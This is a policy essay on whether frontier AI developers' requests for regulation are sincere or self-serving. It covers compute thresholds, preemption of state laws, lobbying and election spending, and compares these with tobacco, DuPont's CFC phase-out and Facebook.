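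Sacks answered by pointing to the compute threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Sacks has a point, because 1% of the compute used to train today's leading models is an odd threshold for a frontier model. But Anthropic's June outline also had a financial threshold. If the bill keeps it, most start-ups will be exempt however large their models are.

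In October Sacks warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he said some of its ideas might be reasonable if applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed computing threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years. Congress could have an agency raise the threshold regularly, though better training methods may also make smaller runs more dangerous.

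Frazier adds that start-ups dispute that the revenue thresholds spare them in practice. He doesn't give their reasons, but large customers might well demand that even exempt suppliers follow the frontier rules.

Thresholds also don't help a newcomer that grows large enough to compete. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says that frontier-only rules let incumbents write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. With the invented figures, a company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue keeps about $12 million of the increase but owes $20 million for compliance. Its revenue has to reach about $523 million before the growth covers that cost. That is a small obstacle, but real costs could be much higher. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth $200 million a year. If the law required every company to hire evaluators on that scale,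 a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 40% of it on them. A newcomer would presumably need fewer evaluators, but the law would have to allow for that.

### Open models

A developer can't take back a model it has released for download, so a power to reverse releases would be useless for open models. A careful regulator would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and might block an open model while approving a closed one with the same abilities. Applying the same test to both would therefore favour companies that sell closed models. The exemption for small developers doesn't solve this, because the open models that compete with Anthropic's best products are likely to come from companies above the thresholds. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) names Meta as the most exposed competitor.

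Anyone can use open models freely, which both threatens Anthropic's sales and worries safety researchers. A law that exempted these models would let a developer avoid every safeguard by publishing its model. Anthropic would have reason to support testing open models whether it cared about safety or sales, so its support is weak evidence of its motive. Its willingness to support public funding for the tests would be better evidence, because that funding would keep the safeguard and remove one of the costs for developers.

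### Who gains from a slowdown?

Suppose a leading developer is four months ahead and its rival gains a month every quarter. Without a rule, the rival catches up in a year. If a law holds both to the same slow pace, the leader stays four months ahead for as long as the law lasts. The leader may also save money on training and sell each model for longer.

The effect reverses if the lead is growing. In a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed their lead was widening because AI was helping them build better AI. If that is right, a limit on self-improvement would take away the leaders' main advantage and would be a sacrifice for Anthropic. Townhall's other article says instead that Meta's open models are about four months behind and would close the gap if Washington stayed out of it, in which case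 a speed limit would protect Anthropic.

The effect on competition also depends on the type of limit. A cap on the rate of progress tends to keep companies in the same order, whereas a capability threshold stops the first company to reach it while the others catch up. A leader that needed six months to satisfy the regulator would lose a four-month lead. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on computing power, which counts somewhat against the idea that he wants to freeze Anthropic's position. But the company with the best safeguards would get past the threshold soonest, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. This is Karpf's point about the head start, though it is also what anyone would want a company to do if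 the safeguards are needed.

Amodei has a non-financial reason to want Anthropic to lead. He writes that its strategy of pulling other companies towards safer practices "works better if you are the leading company". Someone who believes this could sincerely think a rule that helps Anthropic stay ahead also makes the world safer. Outsiders may disagree, and his sincerity wouldn't make the rule fairer to rivals.

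### State laws and lawsuits

The charge that Anthropic wants to escape stricter state laws has the best documentary support. In October Politico published the draft bill, which would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes what the public would have received in exchange:

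- The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one.
- The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators would not need a licence.

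Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that any override should be narrow and that the trade should produce a stronger national policy than the states could achieve alone. He promised to revise the wording. Mowshowitz quoted the reply on his blog, thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and answered that the draft fell well short of the very strong federal standard Anthropic had always demanded in exchange for an override. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he doubted that the draft was clearly better than no law at all.

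Amodei reversed this position in November when he called for a federal floor, but by then Anthropic may have had little to lose from the change. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, had released a summary on 19 November under which more protective state laws would survive. Amodei endorsed a floor eleven days later. He may have listened to the criticism or seen that the override was already losing.

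Sacks also accuses the developers of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. Townhall argues that an audit costs a large company about the same however much harm its products do, while liability grows with the harm. The replies to this accusation are fairly strong. Amodei's November proposal keeps companies liable, and Cimino said that the October draft already preserved the states' common law on liability.

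A company could still benefit in court, because American judges and juries generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. If a company faces a 1% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment, its expected loss is $50 million a year. If a certificate from an official evaluator halved that chance, the expected saving would be $25 million a year, more than the $20 million that compliance costs in the invented example. A clause that preserves liability doesn't remove this benefit, and Congress may not want to remove it if the tests make accidents less likely.

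### Publicity and laws that may never pass

A company might also ask for regulation as advertising, on the theory that every business will want a model so powerful that its maker fears it. Newcomer describes this view in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* and agrees that the message helps Anthropic, especially in recruiting researchers, but thinks it works because the company means it. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta cites a report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the November essay. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the essay, though it does suggest that asking for limits did not frighten them much.

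Publicity can't fully explain the request. A company that only wanted attention could have repeated its warnings and left out the 60 to 90 days. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Publicity for those models earns the company less while they aren't on general sale.

If developers ask only for laws they don't expect to pass, their demands should soften as a law becomes more likely. According to The Business Times, the Democratic victories in the November midterm elections raised the chances of safety legislation, yet Amodei's request after the elections was stricter than the one he made in June. But a presidential veto could still stop a bill, and the October draft, the text closest to becoming law, was much milder than his essays. Cimino explained that Anthropic was still working out whether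 ideas such as pacing could be turned into legal language. That is a fair explanation for leaving out the waiting period, but not for making it so hard to block a dangerous model, because Amodei had been asking for that power since June.

### When the proposer and the public both gain

A commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad. A ban on Sunday liquor sales can reduce drunken violence even if bootleggers profit from it, and a test that catches a dangerous model protects people even if the company that proposed it gains customers. Opponents have commercial interests too, since investors in start-ups and makers of open models may profit if Congress does nothing. Legislators can identify the parts of a proposal that help its author without making anyone safer, and change them.

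Fixed costs are one such part. Congress could charge every covered developer 0.2% of its AI revenue and let the regulator hire the evaluators. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would still pay $20 million, but one with $500 million would pay only $1 million. The small company's disadvantage would shrink but not disappear, because each developer would have to pay for some staff of its own. The evaluators would no longer depend on the companies they inspect for their pay, so they would have no reason to compete by being lenient.

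## What happened when other industries accepted or asked for restrictions?

Tobacco, chemical and internet companies have also asked for rules that would restrict them. Most of these requests are old enough for researchers to have studied who gained and whether the public did.

### Cigarette advertising on television

On 2 January 1971 a federal law took cigarette advertisements off American television and radio. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, had told the Senate that manufacturers would withdraw the advertisements by September 1970 if Congress gave them an antitrust waiver, since a joint withdrawal might count as collusion. The manufacturers turned down the broadcasters' plan to phase out the advertisements over four years, according to *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979).

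Any cigarette manufacturer could have stopped advertising on television on its own, but it would probably have lost customers to competitors that continued. The hockey players faced the same problem. Doron argues that companies advertised mainly to win smokers from each other. They made only about one and a half cents a pack, and taxes and tobacco prices were largely outside their control, so they had little room to compete on price. The industry's average annual spending on advertising rose by half from 1956–63 to 1964–71.

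The advertisements had also begun to hurt the whole industry. From 1968 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, made stations that ran them give anti-smoking messages free airtime worth about $50 million a year. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year while these messages ran. Doron's figures imply that it had fallen by less than 1% a year in the previous four years. A company kept all the customers its advertisements won, but every company lost smokers because of the anti-smoking messages. Once the advertisements stopped, stations no longer had to run the messages. The investment firm Smith, Barney estimated that a ban in 1968 would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two other manufacturers.

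Researchers disagree about how long the ban reduced advertising spending. Doron reports that the industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that its spending stayed well below the 1964–71 average for the next five years. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, also finds a sharp fall at first, but says that spending passed its old level within five years. They may have counted different kinds of spending, because companies moved money into print advertisements, coupons and payments to retailers. The journal version of Qi's paper, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 26% of the recovery to learning, presumably because companies got better at using the media still open to them. If Qi is right, companies responded to the ban by competing through other channels. A limit on one part of AI development could likewise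 shift competition to other parts.

The evidence that the industry gained is fairly good, though not unanimous. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, compared the industry's spending on labour, materials and each kind of advertising from 1963 to 2002 with the cheapest mix that would have produced the same sales. Before the ban, companies spent too much on broadcasting and too little on print. Afterwards, the average inefficiency of the mix fell by about 89%. For the industry as a whole, the best amount of broadcast advertising appeared to be none. One would expect this if the companies' advertisements had largely cancelled each other out. They admit that their test is indirect, because nobody could observe what one company would have gained by advertising while all the others held back.

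Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) found that the ban reduced competition, and Iwasaki and Tremblay cite his finding that profits rose. Studies of share prices are less consistent. A 1988 study suggested that investors expected the ban to help the industry, but the results of Lamdin's *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999) conflicted with earlier work. Wooster and Gallet's *Settling the Smoke* (2005) examined 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971 and found that their effect on a company's shares depended partly on its market share and its reliance on television and radio advertising. A rule that helps an industry as a whole can therefore help some companies much more than others.

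The cigarette companies had benefited from advertising limits before. In the early 1950s they advertised their brands as milder or less irritating than others, which kept reminding smokers of the symptoms, according to *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, a 1986 article in the magazine *Regulation*. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* found that this "fear advertising" lowered the companies' market values in 1953 and 1954, and that their shares rose when it ended, at about the time the FTC prohibited such claims.

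Doron thought the 1971 ban gave the six largest manufacturers almost permanent control of the market, because a newcomer could hardly launch a brand without national advertising. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) gives this some support, finding that smokers were more likely to stay with their usual brand after the ban. But Levy, Chaloupka and colleagues, who reviewed the research on competition in the industry, attributed the market's growing concentration since the 1960s mainly to mergers and the success of Marlboro. The ban may have protected existing companies from newcomers without determining which of them grew.

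The ban's public aim was to reduce smoking, especially among the young. Doron says that it failed, because total sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the next five years. He exaggerates the change, since his figures from before the ban are per person and those from after it include population growth. In Iwasaki and Tremblay's data, smoking per person rose only slightly after the ban and later fell again. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* cites two statistical studies that found no significant effect on total demand. But Tremblay and Tremblay (1999) argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that the ban did reduce smoking, because it weakened competition and so raised prices. If so, the public benefited because the companies competed less.

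Congress could have got more for the public by keeping the anti-smoking messages on the air. In 1979 the FTC was reportedly considering a fund, financed by the tobacco industry, to pay for such messages.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health, but it lobbied against restrictions for over a decade.

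In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had not been willing to switch to other chemicals on its own. It wrote in a statement to the journal *Environmental Conservation* that neither the market nor regulatory policy had "provided the needed incentives" to bring alternatives into use (DuPont, 1986). The company expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were on sale. Its change of position has three main explanations, each with some support.

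DuPont said it followed the science. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. Scientific evidence also seems to have affected the timing of the phase-out. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators who had asked the company to stop production. According to Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of DuPont's strategy, the company's position at that point was that severe cuts were unwarranted. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere was already thinning. Within a week, DuPont decided to phase out CFCs. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during that week.

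Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. DuPont's CFCs earned little because the industry could make more than it could sell. The substitutes were harder to make, so only a few large companies could compete to supply them, and profit margins would be higher. But these companies needed governments to create the market by restricting CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's managers didn't need to discuss money in March 1988 because they had committed to substitutes two years earlier.

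The third explanation is that DuPont feared a law that would bind only American companies. When the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, European producers kept selling them for that use. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. By 1986 Steed believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would restrict DuPont's foreign rivals too. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company's 1987 testimony that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation".

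The hope of a new market was not enough by itself to move DuPont. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company spent nothing on developing them in the early 1980s, when new estimates of ozone loss were much lower and the Reagan administration was unlikely to regulate. The threat of regulation was not enough either, because DuPont had faced that in the 1970s and fought it. The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica changed the situation. It made the danger look more serious and strict regulation more likely, so it is hard to say whether the danger or the prospect of regulation moved DuPont more.

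Smith adds that DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's average until after governments had signed the treaty. European producers had suspected that DuPont wanted limits because it had already made a technical breakthrough it could exploit. The low spending makes that unlikely, but it is consistent with the broader commercial explanation, because the research was not worth much until a rule existed.

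The treaty largely achieved its aim. Governments tightened it in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995. Scientists documented the healing of the ozone layer 30 years later, according to a teaching case on DuPont (INSEAD, 2026). The large chemical companies gained from the market for substitutes, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they couldn't make them.

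DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, so they no longer needed one of its most profitable CFCs or a replacement for it. Governments had accepted DuPont's support but didn't let it decide how far the restrictions would go. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also harmed the ozone layer, though less.

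DuPont's promise of the 1970s worked much less well than the treaty. The company could decide for itself which evidence was reputable, and it was still making CFCs in 1995. It said the US government had asked it to, but Smith thinks it broke its promise. The treaty set quantities and dates, so others could tell whether a producer had complied.

AI developers don't have an obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. If a law stops a company from releasing a model, the company can keep selling older ones, but they are unlikely to be more profitable than the new one. An AI company might therefore need stronger evidence of danger than DuPont did, or a greater fear of domestic rules, before it accepted a limit as strict as the treaty's.

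### Philip Morris and the FDA

In the late 1990s, tobacco companies were fighting in court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of the industry's documents, reports that Philip Morris staff were already preparing for regulation. A confidential company paper from 2000 set out five principles for "strong but sensible" FDA rules, according to the advocacy site PR Watch (*Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*). The first was that the FDA should not infringe on adults' right to choose to smoke.

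Patricia McDaniel and a colleague, Malone, studied Philip Morris's internal documents to find out why the company had changed its mind about tobacco regulation. They concluded that it wanted people to see it as socially responsible, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005). The company worked closely with federal legislators. It also ran polls that offered people a choice between two extremes, so that the public would appear to support its position.

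Philip Morris was less keen on some of the specific duties states tried to impose. The company could have published its ingredients without any law. When Massachusetts wanted to make tobacco companies disclose theirs, Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to make the opposition look local and broad, as *Hiding in the Shadows* describes.

Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, and it supported the bill. Its smaller rivals Reynolds American and Lorillard opposed it, arguing that it would lock in Philip Morris's lead. They had a point, because the law restricted marketing, and a company with the best-known brand needs advertising less than its challengers do. The law also required the FDA's permission for products that were not on sale in February 2007, and Marlboro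 was already on sale then. This looks like a case of raising rivals' costs, although Philip Morris had to accept the same rules.

The law gave the FDA real powers over cigarettes but also limited them. The agency cannot ban cigarettes outright, which fits the first of Philip Morris's principles. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical assessment, points out that regulators must consider whether a new standard is technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled cigarettes. Companies can sue over either question. The law also stops states from setting most product standards of their own. It lets them keep only their fire-safety rules, which they had adopted while the industry was blocking federal action and which required cigarettes that were less likely to start fires.

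The law may have reduced smoking, but that is harder to establish. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it was already falling before the law, and taxes, smoke-free buildings and electronic cigarettes probably contributed. The advantage for Philip Morris is easier to see in the text of the law, though we can't tell from its rivals' opposition how much the company gained in practice.

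### Facebook's call for new rules

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the *Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy, and people's ability to move their data between services. Facebook could have done a good deal about privacy and data transfers by itself, though stricter privacy might have cost it advertising revenue that its rivals would have kept.

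Zuckerberg was more specific in 2021, when he told Congress that platforms should lose some of their legal protection for what users post unless they had adequate systems for removing illegal material. Facebook already had such systems, while smaller platforms might have had to build them, though he suggested that the standard could vary with a platform's size. Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, so there are no results from an American law to compare with his request.

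In January 2025 Zuckerberg complained that Europe had a growing number of laws "institutionalizing censorship". He said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that pressed American companies to remove more content. His 2019 request for regulation was too general to show whether he had changed his mind or had always wanted different rules from the ones Europe chose.

### What the successful rule had in common with the others, and what it did not

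The cigarette ban, the Montreal Protocol and the tobacco law all restricted both the leading company and its main rivals, and the large companies had something to gain from each. These shared features therefore cannot explain why the Montreal Protocol was so much more successful than the other two. A legislator who rejected every rule that helped its sponsor would have rejected the Protocol too.

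The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so cutting production directly reduced the amount that could reach it. The cigarette advertising ban restricted how companies competed for smokers, which had a much less certain connection with how much people smoked. In AI, a power to block a dangerous model is more like the limit on CFCs, while a duty to publish a safety report is more like the advertising ban.

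Governments could also go further than the treaty required, as the United States did with its 1995 deadline. The 2009 tobacco law took powers away from the states, and the advertising ban removed the reason for the free anti-smoking messages. Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden state laws, resembled the tobacco law, while the federal "floor" Amodei now supports is closer to the treaty. It would be sensible to check what existing protection any AI bill would remove, as well as what it would add.

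The treaty's terms became stricter as scientists learned more. DuPont encouraged some of these changes but unsuccessfully opposed some of the limits on its substitutes. The tobacco law also allows regulators to add restrictions, but its procedures give companies several ways to delay them. An AI law will probably need to change often, so it matters a great deal whether a regulator can tighten it without the industry's agreement.

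These comparisons are useful for deciding what to look for in a bill, but not for predicting how it will turn out. Only one of the four cases, CFCs, was a clear success, and it differs from the others in many ways. For instance, CFCs had substitutes, and few companies made them. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Two of the cases come from the same industry, and cigarettes are unusual because their makers profit directly from the behaviour the public wants to reduce.

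The cases are also here because they are well known. Historians are more likely to write about a treaty that saved the ozone layer or a law that helped Marlboro than about a modest rule that worked as the industry requesting it had hoped. Requests that legislatures ignored are even easier to miss. A fairer test would list every restriction that large companies publicly supported in some period, including those that never became law, before looking at the results. Without such a list, nobody can say how often such rules succeed.

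## How can an outsider tell a sincere request from a strategic one?

DuPont's competitors suspected its motives when it endorsed limits on CFCs, and researchers still disagree about those motives decades later. Nobody can determine an AI company's motives from a few essays. But some kinds of conduct are better evidence than others, and outsiders can examine the public records of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

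### Why a general call for regulation says little

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. He answered that an act is evidence of ability if able people find it easier than others do. A difficult degree can be such evidence even if it teaches nothing useful, because weaker students find it harder to finish.

Suppose a reputation for wanting limits is worth 5 to an AI developer, because it helps with recruitment, sales and goodwill in Congress. A speech costs nothing, so sincere and insincere companies both make it, and listeners can't tell them apart. Delaying a release costs 7 in lost business. An insincere company won't give up 7 for a reputation worth 5, but a sincere one also values the extra safety at 4, so it gains 9 in total and chooses to delay.

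If the reputation were worth 8, the insincere company would delay too, and outsiders could no longer tell it from the sincere one. A sacrifice is therefore good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would lose more by making it than it would gain by looking responsible.

### Working out the odds

Real companies are less predictable than this, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a company sincerely wants to be bound. Under Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies those odds by the chance that a sincere company would act as this one did, divided by the chance that an insincere company would. All the numbers here are invented.

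1. The company calls for regulation. Both types do this 90% of the time, and 0.9 divided by 0.9 is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.
2. It delays a model at some cost. A sincere company would do this with a chance of 0.4 and an insincere one with a chance of 0.1. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.
3. It opposes a specific bill that would bind it. A sincere company might do this with a chance of 0.2, because the bill could be badly written, and an insincere one with a chance of 0.6. The ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%.

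Somebody who started more suspicious, at 1 to 4, would end at 1 to 3, or 25%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the company is sincere. A lack of restraint is also evidence, though weaker. If the company had not delayed, the second ratio would have been 0.6 divided by 0.9, and the odds would have fallen only to 2 to 3.

Multiplying in this way works only if each act is separate evidence. Ten essays that repeat the same request count as one piece of evidence, because a company that has written the first can easily write the rest.

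The division into sincere and insincere companies is also too simple. A chief executive can fear the technology and expect to profit from the rule, and as long as the safest rule is also the most profitable one, nothing the company does will show which motive is stronger. It is more useful to ask what the company would do if safety and profit parted. Five tests look for such cases:

- Does the rule bind the company that proposes it at least as tightly as its rivals?
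- Does the company support specific legal text with penalties?
- Does it act before it must?
- Do its lobbying and political spending match its speeches?
- Does its support survive once a law is likely to pass, or once its own market position changes?

### Letters about a bill that would have bound them

California's SB 1047 provides an early example of the second test. State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols that met certain standards, and an early version would have let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

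OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. It argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concern national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

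A company can sincerely prefer federal law, and one way to check is to look at the federal bills it supported instead. OpenAI listed three in its letter and described them as giving Congress's backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, widening access to research resources, and strengthening the AI workforce. As described, none of them would have stopped OpenAI from training or releasing a model.

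Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day. It agreed that Washington might in theory be the best place to deal with national-security risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. That doubt was reasonable, since Congress still had not passed a law to address those risks more than two years later. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

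Even this lukewarm support came only after legislators had weakened the bill. In July Anthropic (2024) had refused to support it without substantial changes. It wanted legislators to drop the proposed state agency and let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also wanted companies to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. Legislators adopted many, but not all, of its suggestions.

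A company that only wanted a weaker law might have written much the same letter. Anthropic's reason was that it was too early for detailed rules, and Amodei repeated this in June 2026. In its August letter, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Amodei asked for binding tests 22 months later. He is more credible because his company had said in advance roughly when it might accept stricter rules.

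Some evidence also points the other way. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 again let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent. The company's legal drafting has therefore been consistent on this point for two years, and more cautious than its chief executive's essays.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta as complaining that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Local News Matters says Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, though Reuters attributes a similar warning to Meta. By then Google had its own safety framework, which Anthropic's July letter described as similar in spirit to the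 protocols in the bill. Google may therefore have objected less to the precautions than to letting a state enforce them.

### Laws that cost their supporters little

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, and Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that dealt mainly with transparency. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 wrote into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

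Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 but repeated that it would prefer federal rules. It was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that major technology trade groups were lobbying against it at the time.

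Endorsing SB 53 committed Anthropic to little it wasn't already doing. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* put the proposed penalties at between $10,000 and $10 million, and the enacted law caps them at $1 million per violation, which a frontier developer could easily pay. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had made similar voluntary commitments and had not endorsed the bill by then, so the endorsement does distinguish Anthropic from them, though it may only mean that Anthropic values a reputation for safety more. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed up to comparable European ones or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

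New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 pose the same difficulty. Both were transparency measures that Anthropic supported. OpenAI also spoke well of the New York law when the governor signed it in December 2025, too late to affect whether it passed. California's SB 813 would be a poor test for a different reason. As introduced in 2025, it would have let private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A company might support such a bill because it wanted either outside checks or protection in court.

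### Lobbying in Europe and in Washington

Companies often say more in private lobbying than in public. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2022 the company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate to require licences for AI, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

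This looks bad for OpenAI, but the documents predate Altman's Senate testimony, and he may have begun to take the risks more seriously by then. The two laws also differed, since he wanted licences for the most capable models, while the European label could have covered ordinary ones. His remark in London is harder to excuse because it came so soon after the testimony.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, along with a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signing was a modest concession, since the Act binds the companies whether they sign or not.

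The US debate over whether federal law should override state laws is a better test, because the safer option and the more convenient one differ. A single national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones, but a company that also wants to be bound should accept an override only if the national rule is strong. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google asked for an override of state laws on frontier models. Both could argue that conflicting state laws would slow them down without making anyone safer, but OpenAI was offering voluntary cooperation in place of binding law.

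Anthropic did better at first. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. But the company's October 2026 draft would have overridden state laws, and he returned to his earlier view only in November. Anthropic therefore took both sides of this question within two months, although its latest position would burden it more than the draft would have.

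### Money in elections

A political donation is usually better evidence than an essay, because it costs money and affects who writes the law. It can also reveal a preference that the donor leaves out of speeches.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, campaigns for a federal framework to replace state regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it $125 million. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. It spent $8 million against him in a June congressional primary, which he lost.

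Brockman and his wife gave the network $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting President Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI says these gifts are personal and don't represent its official position. But Brockman is also one of the two people who wrote OpenAI's November proposal to limit superintelligence, and his money helped defeat the candidate who wrote a law that requires much less of developers.

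Brockman dropped the second $25 million at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He told staff that the committee had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). He did not say he had come to disagree with it. His withdrawal is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's employees would tolerate, but only weak evidence that he had changed his mind about regulation.

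Anthropic gave about $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. That was half of what the group had raised by then. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the group's network spent $15 million to support Bores. Its successful candidates include Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who shaped Colorado's AI law. This spending matches Amodei's speeches and carries a risk for Anthropic. Wiener's 2024 bill was stricter than Anthropic wanted, and as a member of Congress he can propose something similar without the company's approval.

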